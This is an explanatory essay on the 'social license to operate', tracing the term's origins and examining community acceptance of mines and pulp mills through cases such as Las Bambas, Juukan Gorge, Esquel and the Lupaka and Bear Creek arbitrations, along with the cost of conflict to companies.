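# The social license to operate: public acceptance of hazardous industries and of AI developers

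## What is a social license to operate, and where did the idea come from?

A social license to operate (social license for short) is the continuing acceptance of a company or project by the people it affects. Unlike a legal license, it is not issued by a government. The phrase spread in the 1990s among managers in mining, energy and chemicals, who had found that a company could meet the government's requirements and still be unable to operate. Whether the term also applies to companies that build AI is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines it.

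Las Bambas, a copper mine in the Peruvian Andes, faced the kind of trouble those managers had in mind. The mine supplies about 2% of the world's copper, and its operator, MMG, belongs to a Chinese state company. In November 2021, residents of the province of Chumbivilcas blocked the dirt road that trucks use to carry the copper towards the coast. *MMG shuts down Las Bambas copper mine as talks fail* (2021) reports that they wanted jobs and money from a mine that, they said, brought them little. Government officials met the community on 30 November without reaching an agreement. In a statement printed in NS Energy's *MMG to cease production at Las Bambas due to ongoing road blockade* (2021), MMG blamed "excessive commercial demands". Supplies could not get in, about 50,000 tonnes of copper in concentrate was stuck on site, and in December the mine stopped production. S&P Global (2022) reported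 that it restarted around the new year, after the community agreed to lift the blockade.

Roadblocks shut the Las Bambas mine, although no ministry had revoked a permit. S&P Global's *MMG to halt Las Bambas copper mine operations mid-December if roadblocks remain* (2021) also lists permitting delays among the factors holding down MMG's output that year.

Frank Vanclay, who studies the social impacts of large projects at the University of Groningen, has written the fullest history of the term, *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (2026). It defines a social license as the extent to which local communities and other stakeholders approve of a project, company or organization. His earlier reading list for IAIA, an association of impact assessors, *Social Licence to Operate*, tied the term more closely to host communities, the people who live near a company's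 facility and bear its local effects, and noted that some writers extend it to national and international campaign groups. *The Social Licence to Operate: Activist Weapon, Industry Shield, Empty Buzzword, or Vital Ethical Tool* records definitions that also require negotiation with the community, or that require the project to meet an outside standard such as sustainable development. Under the last kind of definition, a polluting mine has no social license even if its neighbors are content with it. The simpler definition, based on whether the affected people accept the project, seems better because it lets us ask separately whether they should.

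### Who came up with it

Most writers credit Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold-mining company Placer Dome, with the term, which he used at a World Bank conference in March 1997. Cooney (2017) gives the same account in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, where he describes when and why he introduced it. A smaller group credits Henson Moore, who used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996. In August 2024, Vanclay still named Moore in the IAIA list as the first user, although Moore had told him in 2018 that he had not invented the term and did not remember where he got it.

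Vanclay then searched newspaper databases and digitized books, and found three uses earlier than both. The earliest is in Florence Hamrick's doctoral thesis in education, which she defended in November 1995. She wrote that society's broad understanding of what colleges are for gives them "something like a social license to operate". On 17 June 1996 John Colligan, a regional director at Shell, told an oil-industry audience that a company which mishandled its affairs could damage its reputation, its operations and its customers' confidence, and eventually lose its "social licence to operate". In August 1996 Don Argus, who ran National Australia Bank, said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on their social licence. He took it to consist of trust, reputation and the perception that a bank adds real value to communities.

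The earliest known users of the phrase were a doctoral student, an oil executive and a banker. Argus explained what he meant by it, but all three used it as if it were already common. Vanclay concludes that it was already in circulation and that nobody may ever find out who used it first.

The idea without the word "social" is older still. In January 1993 the Royal Society of Arts in London opened an inquiry, "Tomorrow's Company", into what would keep British business competitive. Its final report, of June 1995, uses "licence to operate" 14 times in 33 pages without defining it, but the context makes the meaning clear. A company has to keep public confidence in the legitimacy of its operations. The inquiry team contrasted this outlook with that of "yesterday's companies", which cling to the notion that the law adequately describes what the public will accept. Mark Goyder, who directed the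 inquiry, had written in March 1993 that the phrase was a crude way of describing all the relationships a business must manage to keep its room to manoeuvre. He pictured the business as a gymnast on a trampoline pulled at its four corners by customers, investors, employees and the community, a much wider group than the neighbors of a mine. In November 1996 a columnist in the *Investors Chronicle* misquoted the inquiry's report and added the word "social".

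Goyder did not claim the idea either. He told Vanclay by email in October 2025 that he had heard it around 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was often used in the extractive industries. Brad Gentry, a Yale academic who used "social license" in print in 1997, vaguely remembered it from chemical companies and their Responsible Care program, the industry's voluntary safety and environmental code. These memories are some thirty years old and deserve less weight than dated texts, though a *Financial Times* article of June 1993 does quote the chemical company ICI on its wish to protect and develop its "licence to operate". Vanclay's finding that neither Cooney nor Moore was first looks secure. His suggestion that the London inquiry spread the idea around the world is a reasonable guess, and he presents it as a guess. Cooney may also be partly right that the idea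 developed inside the mining industry, if Malpas was reporting how mining and oil managers already talked.

### Why it matters that managers introduced it

Except for Hamrick, the people who first spread the phrase ran companies or advised them. The early users that Vanclay found include no village leaders or Indigenous organizations, and these users were describing a risk to the business rather than a right that communities held. Colligan listed the loss of the license last among the indirect costs. Goyder wrote that good measures would let a business show what it was achieving "and thus avoid regulation". Cooney says the concept arose as mining companies came to understand the political and social risks around their projects.

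A manager who starts from there takes the project as given and asks how to get the license and keep it. Residents who question whether there should be a mine at all have to argue for refusing a license that the company has defined. Sometimes the company has literally written the definition. In 1997 the new chief executive of MacMillan Bloedel, a Canadian forestry company, told his managers to improve its "social licence". They could not find a definition, so they made one up, which was meeting social expectations beyond the law. The definition isn't bad, but a company that sets the standard is also well placed to claim that it has met it.

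The phrase spread beyond managers. In May 1998 a reader wrote to the *Sydney Morning Herald* that executives should see their social license as restricting them from throwing people out of work and damaging rural communities. In 2017 Cooney remarked that opponents of mining asserted the need for a social license as an inviolable principle, and that many people might think it had come from civil society. Managers now use the phrase to mean a risk to manage, while opponents use it to mean a power of veto, and much of the argument about whether a company "has" a social license is about which meaning is intended.

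### Legitimacy, and three ways of having it

The metaphor builds on legitimacy, an older idea from the study of organizations. Legitimacy is the perception that an organization's conduct is proper by the standards of those judging it. That perception may be undeserved, since people can think well of a mine that is poisoning their river or badly of one that isn't.

The sociologist Mark Suchman organized the research on legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), an article that later writers rely on heavily. He distinguishes pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy according to what people base their judgment on.

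Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. A farmer, for example, accepts a mine because it employs her son and buys her potatoes. By both sides' accounts, the dispute in Chumbivilcas seems to have been largely about such benefits. Residents wanted jobs and contributions, and MMG thought they were asking for too much.

Moral legitimacy rests on the belief that the activity is right, whoever gains from it. A miner may earn a good wage and still think it wrong that the company moved a graveyard to dig the pit. In August 2026, Indigenous residents and landowners in Mati, in the southern Philippines, barricaded Hallmark Mining's operations. One of their banners read, in translation, "We want mining, not their system." SunStar's *Macambol blockade persists as residents demand mining dialogue* (2026) quotes a village councilor who said that the company had ignored letters asking for talks and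 that the issue was one of justice and fairness. According to the regulator, Hallmark's agreement with the state ran until June 2029. By this account, which comes from one regional newspaper and includes no reply from the company, the residents objected to how the company had treated them, not to a mine as such.

Cognitive legitimacy rests on people finding an organization comprehensible and taking it for granted, whereas the other kinds rest on people judging it. In a town where the mine has been open for four generations, people may never ask whether it should be there. Reinecke and Bommel, in a note on Suchman's scheme, describe these assumptions as subconscious. That presumably makes this the most comfortable kind of legitimacy for a company to have. It is also hard to observe, since residents who have never considered the question have no opinion to report.

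Suchman also discusses how organizations gain, maintain and repair each kind of legitimacy. Anything an organization does to appear legitimate is called legitimation, whether or not its conduct changes. A mine can respond to a complaint about dust by wetting its roads or by sponsoring the school, and either might work. So people's belief that a company is legitimate is weak evidence about how it behaves.

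### Acceptance, approval, trust and consent

These four things are different, and a mine can have some without the others, but writers on the social license use the words for them almost interchangeably. The IAIA list includes the phrase "approval or acceptability", and in December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, explained a social license as broad community consent.

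Acceptance is less demanding than approval or trust. A family beside the haul road that dislikes the trucks but puts up with them accepts the mine. Approval means being in favor. A shopkeeper in the same village who would vote for a second pit approves of the mine. Trust is a willingness to be exposed to harm from someone else's actions. A farmer who keeps watering his cattle below the waste dam because the engineers tell him it is sound trusts the company, though he may not like it.

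Unlike all of these, consent is an act in which someone entitled to decide agrees to a particular proposal at a particular time, and could have refused. For example, an assembly consents when it votes to sign an access agreement. International standards call for this kind of consent, known as free, prior and informed consent, from Indigenous peoples before a project begins on their lands. Consent leaves a record of who agreed to what, whereas acceptance can fade within months without anyone deciding anything. Talking to people does not by itself amount to any of the four. Ellis, speaking about Ok Tedi, a mine in Papua New Guinea whose sediment had fouled the river system downstream, conceded that BHP had talked to the people worst hit without listening carefully enough.

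### What the word "license" gets wrong

A social license has no issuing office, document or expiry date, unlike a mining permit, which an office grants in writing to a named holder, usually for a set term. Peru relied on this difference in an arbitration brought by Lupaka Gold, a Canadian company. Lupaka lost its Invicta gold mine after members of the rural community of Parán blocked the access road in October 2018 and later seized the site, although the ministry had granted permits for the project. IISD's *Defining self-determination amid state constraints* recounts Peru's argument that a social license is an informal, unwritten and ever-changing agreement between a company and a community, "not a formal permit or a state responsibility", and that getting one had been Lupaka's job. Peru's description of a social license is accurate, but in June 2025 the tribunal held Peru responsible for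 the community's acts and awarded Lupaka $40.4 million, according to IISD's *Acts of the rural communities are attributable to the state* (2026).

There is also no agreement on who can grant the license. Invicta had an agreement with the community of Lacsanga to work in its territory, but Parán claimed the same land, as Wolters Kluwer's *Lupaka v. Peru* explains, and closed the road. The Chumbivilcas blockade was about 200 km from Las Bambas, according to Mining Weekly's *MMG to cease production at Peru copper mine*, so the people who stopped the mine lived along its road, not beside its pit. In June 2026 a group calling itself the Radical Reform Movement halted copper shipments from Oyu Tolgoi, the huge mine in the Gobi Desert that Rio Tinto owns jointly with the Mongolian state. The group demanded a larger share of mining revenue for Mongolians in general. Associated Press' *Protesters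 block copper exports to China from Rio Tinto mine in Mongolia* (2026) does not identify the protesters as neighbors of the mine. The idea of a social license does not specify whether a whole nation may withhold it or only the herders nearby.

It is just as unclear who holds a social license. According to the banner in Mati, mining had one but the company did not. Goyder thought each firm's license depended partly on how business as a whole behaved.

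Vanclay accepts most of this but still finds the phrase useful, as long as people treat it only as a metaphor. He argues that communities grant a social license and that companies cannot assert that they have one. He also describes it as a continuing relationship, so assessing it at a single moment is misleading. He adds that nobody should try to measure it, but this seems to conflict with his own definition of a social license as the *extent* of people's approval, which implies an amount.

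His most practical warning is that the absence of protest does not show that a mine has a social license, although he writes that obvious protest shows it lacks one. People may keep quiet because they approve, but they may also be afraid, badly organized, dependent on the mine's wages, or convinced that nobody will listen. The warning seems right, but his claim about obvious protest is probably too strong. Videos of the Mongolian blockade showed a small group of people and a barrier of tires, which was enough to stop the trucks but is very little evidence of what most Mongolians think of the mine.

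MMG says Las Bambas has operated stably since March 2023, as Gestión's *Tragedia en Perú y tormentas en Chile agravan problemas de suministro* reported in August 2026, but in October 2026 the company was still struggling to get access to the land it wants for a third pit. Infobae's *Las Bambas* (2026) explains that MMG holds the state's concession for the copper, but the Indigenous community of Pamputa owns the surface, and informal miners are already working the deposit. Pamputa has proposed to buy the mining rights to that area, legalize the work of about 3,000 of the informal miners and sell MMG the ore. MMG would rather buy the land.

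## How does a social license differ from a government permit?

Unlike a permit, a social license has no document or issuing office. The two also differ in how they end and in what a company can do about losing them.

| | Government permit | Social license |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | An agency that the law empowers | The people affected, whom no law lists |
| On what terms | Written conditions, such as a limit on a pollutant | Expectations, which vary from group to group |
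| For how long | Usually a set term | As long as people go on accepting the activity |
| How it ends | It expires, or the agency revokes it by a legal procedure | People stop accepting the activity, with or without notice |
| What appeal exists | Usually a higher official or a court | None, though the company can negotiate or change its conduct |

Social licenses and government permits overlap in practice. Some countries require local acceptance by law, for instance by letting a municipality veto a nuclear waste storage site. Even where the law doesn't require it, officials and companies pay attention to what local residents think.

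### What happened at fourteen pulp mills

The fullest evidence on how permits and public acceptance work together comes from pulp mills. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) examined why some mills polluted less than the law allowed. They chose pulp because it was a hard test. Neighbors and campaigners had good reason to object to the smell and to dioxin, a persistent poison produced by bleaching pulp with chlorine. But pulp is a commodity with thin and erratic profits, and mills can rarely charge more for making it cleanly.

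The researchers studied seven mills in the United States, four in British Columbia and three in Australia and New Zealand, all using the same basic technology. The sample was not random, since they chose three mills for their good environmental reputation and two for an average or poor one. In about 70 interviews, they questioned managers at each mill and, in most cases, head-office staff, regulators or activists who knew it. The journal version, *Social license and environmental protection* (2004), appeared two years later.

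For nine of the American and Canadian mills, the researchers could compare discharges in 1998–1999 with the permit limits. On average, these mills released 38% of the oxygen-demanding pollution (organic waste that uses up the oxygen in water as it rots) and 36% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. For oxygen-demanding pollution, individual mills ranged from 18% to 85% of the limit.

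Pressure from neighbors may not explain these figures. A mill that runs right at its limit breaks the law whenever a pump fails, so a prudent manager builds in spare capacity even if the neighbors have never complained. Discharges might also be low relative to the limit because the permit was lax.

Spending on smells is better evidence. Officials at a mill in British Columbia said they had spent $13 million (probably Canadian) on odor control that no law required, in order "to pacify the community". Complaints had been running at 300 to 350 a year, but there had been about 50 so far that year when the researchers visited. Managers at another mill worried about the plume from its stack, which thousands of drivers could see from a busy highway, and thought condensers were worth paying for even though the plume was 99.5% water. A mill in Georgia chose not to fight its town over the color of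 its wastewater, although its permit did not cover color. These managers were responding to what people could see and smell, and it isn't obvious that spending money on the steam would help the environment.

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) compares two mills in Washington State, TS and JF, under the same laws and the same agencies. TS stands on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and commuters, and its environmental manager met with most of the local environmental groups two or three times a month. When a pipe burst and foam spread over the bay, the mill phoned the regulators and the community. JF is the main employer in a small, remote town. It released nearly four times as much oxygen-demanding pollution as TS, even after the researchers lowered its figure to account for a dirtier process in part of the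 mill. JF's owner was also the larger company and had more money. Pressure from neighbors may well explain the difference, but the comparison covers only two mills, and TS opened up to activists only after a change of management.

One mill in the sample stonewalled its neighbors. Local groups were considering lawsuits and fighting its plan for a new waste dump, so it faced the cost of shipping the waste to another district. Management broke off brief talks, apparently on instructions from head office, and by the time the researchers came, community groups were not welcome on the site. Based on details in the 2003 article, this seems to be the British Columbia mill labeled RC. If so, its pollution was unremarkable. It released about half as much chlorinated waste per ton of pulp as TS, the mill that phoned people when its pipe burst, probably because British Columbia had ordered its mills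 to eliminate that kind of waste by the end of 2002. So a mill can be on terrible terms with its neighbors and still be cleaner, in some respects, than one that works hard for their trust.

Gunningham and colleagues could not quantify social pressure because activists asked for different things at different mills, and managers' responses changed what activists asked for next. The researchers therefore could not test statistically whether more pressure led to less pollution, and the case for the social license rests largely on what managers said about their own motives. Managers have some reason to describe those motives favorably, although "pacify" is an unflattering word.

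Kagan and colleagues concluded that the largest cuts in pollution came from expensive equipment that mills installed because regulations required it or soon would. But mills under the same regulator still differed from one another more than jurisdictions did. Social pressure seems to help explain why some mills went further than others after the law had led all of them to improve.

### Three licenses that affect one another

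The researchers used the interviews to develop a model in which a mill needs a regulatory and an economic license as well as a social one. The regulatory license consists of the mill's permits and legal duties, and the economic license of the demands from investors, lenders and customers that the mill must meet to stay in business. The model is useful because it shows how a change in one license changes the others.

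Social pressure tightened both the regulatory and the economic license of pulp mills in British Columbia. In November 1988 scientists found dioxin in shellfish near the mills. Greenpeace and other campaigners protested, the province tightened its limits the next year, and in 1991 it ordered mills to stop releasing chlorinated organic waste by the end of 2002. Greenpeace also organized a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and some customers then asked Canadian mills for chlorine-free pulp. Between 1991 and 1998 the highest discharge among the province's mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7.

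Regulators can strengthen the social license. British Columbia published a scorecard of mills' environmental records, and managers worked to avoid ranking poorly on it. One manager explained that regulators were "more forgiving" than the public.

Good relations with neighbors can also ease the terms of a company's regulatory license. One company wanted to start cleaning up a contaminated site but could not get the government to approve a plan. Environmental groups took the company's side, and the agencies settled, which saved the company millions of dollars, according to its manager. In Washington State, regulators required TS and JF to draw up a program to control dioxin. The regulators got on well with TS and gave it 18 months to submit one engineering report. JF had ten months to deliver three documents, two of which needed the agency's approval.

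The economic license mostly limits how far a mill can go in reducing pollution. One mill in British Columbia invested about a billion Canadian dollars in new facilities and tried making pulp without chlorine. The paper was cream-colored and cost more, and too few customers wanted it, so the mill went back to using some chlorine. Managers elsewhere told the researchers they considered this a failed experiment. A regulation that binds every mill avoids the problem because no competitor can undercut a mill that cleans up. This is probably the main reason the law led to large reductions in pollution, while pressure from neighbors led to smaller ones.

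The model explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Rorie (2013), in *Testing the Influence of Various "Licenses" in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior*, gave business people hypothetical scenarios and asked how likely they would be, in the manager's place, to break environmental rules or to exceed them. Pressure from the three licenses only partly predicted their answers, and measures of what each person stood to gain or lose predicted them better. When she pooled earlier studies of real firms' behavior, she found more support for a link between outside pressure and offending.

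The original researchers found a clearer limit when they studied small trucking companies. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) covers 16 firms in California and Texas whose estimated emissions varied more than twentyfold. The variation came mainly from the economics of each firm's market segment, and social pressure hardly mattered. A pulp mill stays in one place and people in town know who owns it, but few people know or care who owns an old truck they see on the road. Large fleets with well-known names, such as UPS and Walmart, had done more than the law required.

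### A lawful blast at Juukan Gorge

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand its Brockman iron ore mine. The shelters held traces of human occupation going back 46,000 years and were sacred to the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples. The blast was legal because Rio Tinto had approval under section 18 of the state's Aboriginal heritage law. According to Mining Technology, such approval allows a landowner to damage or destroy an Indigenous site.

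The company also had a series of signed agreements, going back to 2006, in which the PKKP promised not to oppose its section 18 applications. But according to Mining Technology, Rio Tinto had considered four ways to expand the mine, some of which would have spared the shelters, and its chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had presented only one of them to the owners. The option it chose gave access to eight million more tonnes of high-grade ore than the others, worth about A$135 million at the time. So the company had a permit and what looked like the community's agreement, but the owners had not known that other options existed.

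No agency shut the Brockman mine, rated at 42 million tonnes a year, and Rio Tinto's other mines in the region also kept operating. The penalty came through investors. Fortune (2020) reported that Jacques, iron ore head Chris Salisbury and corporate relations head Simone Niven agreed to step down amid an investor backlash, only weeks after the chairman had said that Jacques had the board's support. Salisbury left his post at once, while Jacques could stay until March 2021, according to Argus Media's *Rio Tinto bosses depart after heritage site destruction*. In terms of the three licenses, public anger affected the company through its economic license, because shareholders had the power to remove executives and the PKKP did not.

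Changing the law proved harder. In its interim report, the inquiry called the legal protection of Indigenous heritage "completely inadequate", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia inquiry recommends Rio Tinto pay compensation for ‘inexcusable’ destruction* (2020). It also wanted companies to drop the "gag clauses" that stop Aboriginal peoples from speaking out against developers, according to The Conversation's *Juukan Gorge inquiry puts Rio Tinto on notice*. The final report, Parliament of Australia's *A Way Forward* (2021), emphasized that Juukan Gorge was not unique. Its central demand was that traditional owners have a "right to withhold consent" to developments on their country, as Allam (2021) reported in *Juukan Gorge inquiry calls for overhaul of Australia’s ‘grossly inadequate’ Aboriginal heritage*.

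Western Australia passed a new heritage law in 2021, but farmers and other landowners complained. In August 2023, less than six weeks after the law had taken full effect, the state government announced that it would scrap it. The state went back to its 1972 law with some amendments. Native title holders can now ask a tribunal to review a section 18 decision, which previously only the landowner could do, but they still cannot veto one.

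### When the law takes up the idea

Free, prior and informed consent turns part of the social license into a formal procedure. People must be able to decide without coercion, before the project begins, and knowing what it involves. At Juukan Gorge the owners agreed before the blast, but their agreement was not informed, and it is doubtful whether it was free, since they had already signed away their right to object.

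Owen and Kemp (2014) explain in *‘Free prior and informed consent’, social complexity and the mining industry* that the idea of free, prior and informed consent came from the global Indigenous movement and its claims to self-determination. The social license, by contrast, came from managers thinking about risk. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to obtain this consent for projects that affect Indigenous lands. An older treaty, Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, strictly speaking requires only consultation. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, includes consent in its standards, and by 2014 a small but growing number of states had put it into national law.

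Such consent is more definite than a social license, because the law or standard specifies whom the developer has to ask. But Owen and Kemp found no accepted definition of the process, or even of what counts as consent. It was unclear, for example, whether a majority suffices or whether a community can change its mind when the mine expands. Companies were still arguing about whether a refusal had to stop the project. The mining industry's international council asked its members to agree with each community on what consent would mean and then to seek it, which commits them only to trying. Where a government punishes dissent, a company that invites people to refuse a project may also be exposing them to reprisals.

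In Bear Creek v. Peru, arbitrators ruled on a compensation claim from a company that lacked local support. Bear Creek, a Canadian company, planned a silver mine at Santa Ana, near the Bolivian border. Peru's constitution bars foreigners from owning mines within 50 km of the border unless the government declares a public necessity, which it did for Santa Ana in a 2007 decree. In 2011 large protests, mainly by Aymara communities, paralyzed much of the surrounding region, and in June the government revoked the decree. In November 2017 the tribunal ruled that the revocation was an unlawful expropriation. Bear Creek had claimed more than $500 million, mostly for the value of the unbuilt mine, but the tribunal awarded it about $18 million plus interest, based on what it had spent.

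Peru argued that the company had brought the unrest on itself by failing to win over the communities. The majority of the tribunal rejected this, largely because the government had known about the company's outreach and supported it at the time. Philippe Sands, the arbitrator Peru appointed, agreed that Peru had broken the treaty but would have halved the damages. In his partial dissent, he accepted that Convention 169 binds states and not companies, but he thought the company still had to take the communities' rights into account and earn their trust. He thought its failure to do so had contributed to its loss, and that an investment treaty does not insure a company against that failure.

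Sands's argument seems stronger, since the government could not have earned the communities' trust for the company, though it is hard to see why the reduction should be exactly half. But even he used the missing social license only to reduce what Peru owed. Peru tried a similar argument in the Lupaka case and lost again. Both arbitrations were about who should pay for a mine that people had stopped, and neither tribunal had the power to decide whether the mine should open.

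### Does an unwritten license undermine the rule of law?

Under the rule of law, people can find out in advance what the rules are, the same rules apply to everyone, and someone impartial decides who has broken them. A social license provides none of these protections. A company can do everything its permits require and still lose its project because expectations have changed, another village wants a share, or a few people have blocked the only road. It has no court to appeal to. Voters elsewhere in the country, who may want the tax revenue and who elected the government that approved the project, have no say. And a company that pays to end one blockade gives other groups a reason to start their own.

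Defenders of the social license reply that permits often leave out the people who bear the harm. The Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining's *Fixing Australia’s shocking record of Indigenous heritage destruction* argues that traditional owners lacked even a right to object under Australian heritage law, so developers routinely destroyed their heritage. In other cases the law protects people but officials do not apply it. Gunningham had earlier studied an asbestos mine where the dust grossly exceeded the legal limit. The regulators were so close to the company that they warned it before inspections, and both the regulators and the company ignored complaints from workers and residents.

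This reply shows that complying with a permit doesn't settle whether a company has treated people properly, but not that the company would treat them any better under an unwritten license. People whom the permit process ignores may well lack influence outside it too. Gunningham and colleagues point out that poor or badly organized communities struggle to get anyone to act on their demands. One Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on the river banks because it was confident that its local critics had no leverage, and the regulators agreed with the mill that the damage was minimal.

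So the objection is a good reason not to treat the social license as a binding rule that a company can break. It is a much weaker argument against people who refuse to sell their land, stop buying a company's paper or lobby for a stricter permit, all of which the law already allows. It is also weaker if the permit process gives affected people a hearing, with written rules and deadlines. New Zealand's Resource Management Act let individuals challenge any change to a mill's permit. One mill received 169 submissions in 1994–95, and 32 people spoke at the public hearings. People at the mills told the researchers that the mills had become much more responsive to local concerns, since an unhappy neighbor could now delay a new process, possibly for years.

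## How do communities stop a permitted project, and what does it cost the company?

People who oppose a permitted mine usually can't revoke its permit. They can delay the work until it costs the company more than it is willing to pay, or until a government or a court steps in. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) traces how this happens. It draws on an analysis of 50 conflicts between mining companies and communities, most of them after 2000, and on 45 confidential interviews, mainly with people who worked for mining, oil and gas companies.

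The researchers chose conflicts that had dragged on or escalated and were well enough documented to study. The media and campaign groups also tend to publicize dramatic cases. The sample is therefore useful for learning how serious conflicts unfold, but not for estimating how often mines face them.

### From complaint to blockade

A conflict starts with harm that people have suffered or expect to suffer. In the 50 cases, the parties argued most often about pollution and about access to water and other natural resources. The next most common issues were complaints that nobody had asked for the community's consent at the outset and worries about health and safety. Many communities also had underlying grievances about who got the money or how the company consulted them. At Minas Conga, a gold and copper project in northern Peru, the owners planned to destroy or alter four mountain lagoons, using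 two to supply the mine with water and two to hold its waste. Residents feared for their water and protested for months.

In the cases that Franks and colleagues studied, people's fears were more likely to lead to conflict if the company ignored them, if its engineers dismissed them as unscientific, if outside organizations publicized the danger, or if the government failed to mediate in a way that people thought impartial. Engineers who are right about the risk to water can still make a blockade more likely by dismissing people's concerns.

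Communities usually start by lodging grievances with the company or a government agency, running campaigns or going to court. Physical protest tends to come later, so the company normally has time to respond. Even so, protesters blockaded the project in 25 of the 50 cases. People died in 21, someone damaged private property in 17, and the project was suspended or abandoned in 15. The article describes each of the last three counts as "around one-third", which is about right for property damage and for suspension or abandonment but too low for deaths, at 42%.

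A blockade can do a lot of damage because a mine depends on a few roads and cables. One interviewee described a conflict that halted an entire operation by shutting down a few power lines, at a cost of $750,000 a day.

### What a delay costs

A company that has to stop work still pays for staff and equipment, and its revenue arrives later. Interviewees named this as the most frequent cost of conflict. A delay costs about $10,000 a day in early exploration, when a few geologists are living in a camp, and up to $50,000 a day once the company is drilling. For a mine that costs $3–5 billion to build, several interviewees put the loss at roughly $20 million a week, or almost $3 million a day. That figure is in net present value, which counts a dollar earned later as worth less than a dollar earned now.

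Franks and colleagues compared the weekly figure with the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month construction delay in 2010 added $750 million to the project's cost, or about $19 million a week. The figures are less comparable than they seem, because the first measures the lost value of delayed production and the second measures additional project cost, but they suggest that the order of magnitude is right.

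Other losses, such as managers' time, are easier to overlook. One company assumed that the manager of a mine or other asset would spend 5% of their time on risks involving the community and other outside groups, but in one Asia-Pacific country managers spent 35–50%. Another company reviewed a dozen of its projects, scaled up the results, and attributed more than $6 billion in costs over two years to "nontechnical risks". This category also includes slow permits and national politics, so only part of the sum came from conflict with communities. The estimates may also be too high, because some interviewees wanted figures like these to help community-relations staff argue for their work inside the company.

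### Redesign, abandonment or force

When a delay becomes expensive enough, the company can change the project, give it up, or rely on the state to force it through.

Anglo American changed its plans for Quellaveco, a copper project in southern Peru. Highland farmers feared losing water, commercial growers downstream worried about irrigation, and residents objected to permanently moving the region's main river. The conflict held up investment until a newly elected regional government brought the parties together. After long talks, the company agreed to take water from other sources and to restore the river's course after mining. In 2014 it confirmed that the redesign had raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. Some of the extra $1.7 billion paid for avoiding harm that farmers would otherwise have borne, so not all of it was a cost of protest.

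At Minas Conga, the owners suspended construction in November 2011 at the request of Peru's government. Newmont, the majority owner, reported capital spending of $1.455 billion on the project between 2010 and 2012.

Meridian Gold lost its Esquel project in Argentina, although nobody had the legal power to veto it at the time. The company acquired the deposit, which is a few kilometers from a city of about 30,000 people, in 2002. In March 2003 the city held a non-binding referendum on the mine. The Northern Miner's *Meridian hammered by local Esquel vote* (2003) put turnout at about 75%, with roughly 80% of voters against the mine. Earlier that year Meridian's chief executive, Brian Kennedy, had estimated that about 10% of the people in Esquel did not want mining. Kennedy said water was the community's main concern, but Meridian had not finished its water study before the vote, according to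 The Northern Miner's *Meridian slams brakes at Argentine project* (2003). Meridian's shares fell 14.6% in Toronto on the first trading day after the vote.

Meridian wrote down the value of Esquel by $379 million three years later. NNBW's *Despite write-down, Meridian working on Argentine project* reported that accounting rules required a write-off once a project had been stalled for that long, so the date is a poor guide to when the company lost the money. The mine would have cost only about $100 million to build, so most of the write-down was presumably what Meridian had paid for the deposit. In July 2006 the province banned most mining in the area for three years, and BNamericas' *Meridian completely rules out Esquel gold project* (2007) reported that the company had given up. Meridian was still completing its permits when the city voted, so Esquel is an example of residents stopping a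 mine before it was fully permitted.

In the Indian state of Orissa, the mining company Vedanta had environmental permits for a bauxite mine, but the government revoked them in 2010 after long protests over land, the environment and Indigenous rights. Vedanta's shares fell by around 10%. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ruled that the mine could go ahead only if the village councils in the area supported it, and all 12 refused. Vedanta had to find ore elsewhere for the billion-dollar refinery that the mine was supposed to supply.

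Governments sometimes use force to get a project open, but it can still be stopped later. Guatemala declared a state of siege in May 2013 amid protests against the Escobal silver mine, which began operating the following January. About three years later, a court suspended the mine's license because nobody had adequately consulted the Xinca, the Indigenous people of the area.

### Why opponents have more leverage before a mine opens

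Franks and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the suspensions and abandonments they counted occurred during the feasibility stage, when the company is working out whether and how to build, and during construction. Residents have reason to organize at these stages because they are feeling the project's first large effects and many temporary workers are arriving from elsewhere. Impact assessments and final investment decisions also give a campaign a definite target.

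The company also has more reason to give in early, when the project is smaller and engineers can still move a waste dam by changing the plans. Later, the company has sunk its capital and changes are expensive. Once revenue starts coming in, both the company and the government have a stronger interest in defending the mine.

A hypothetical example shows why the money already spent matters so much. Suppose a mine will be worth $5 billion once it is running and costs $4 billion to build, so the company expects to gain $1 billion. If opposition adds $1.5 billion to the cost before construction starts, the company would lose $500 million by going ahead, so it should walk away. If the same opposition appears after the company has spent $3 billion, finishing the mine will take another $2.5 billion, including the $1.5 billion to deal with the opposition. The company should carry on because the finished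 mine will be worth $5 billion, even though the project as a whole will lose $500 million.

A blockade late in construction may be very expensive for the company and still not stop the mine. According to Franks and colleagues, companies that meet conflict early are more likely to withdraw or fundamentally redesign the project, while those that meet it late are more likely to adjust the design or add social programs. A social program such as a new clinic may be welcome, but it compensates people for a polluted river without cleaning it.

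### How much prevention is worth

A company can use the nine-month delay to work out how much it should be willing to spend to avoid one. Suppose a company planning a similar mine sees a 30% chance of a delay that would cost it $750 million. Its expected loss is 0.3 × $750 million, or $225 million. A precaution pays for itself if it reduces that expected loss by more than it costs. The precautions below, with their costs and effects, are invented.

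| Precaution | Cost | Chance of delay afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Worth it to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the water study and hold hearings before fixing the design | $10 million | 20% | $75 million | Yes |
| Take water from a source that farmers don't use | $100 million | 10% | $150 million | Yes |
| Move the waste dam to another valley | $250 million | 0% | $225 million | No |

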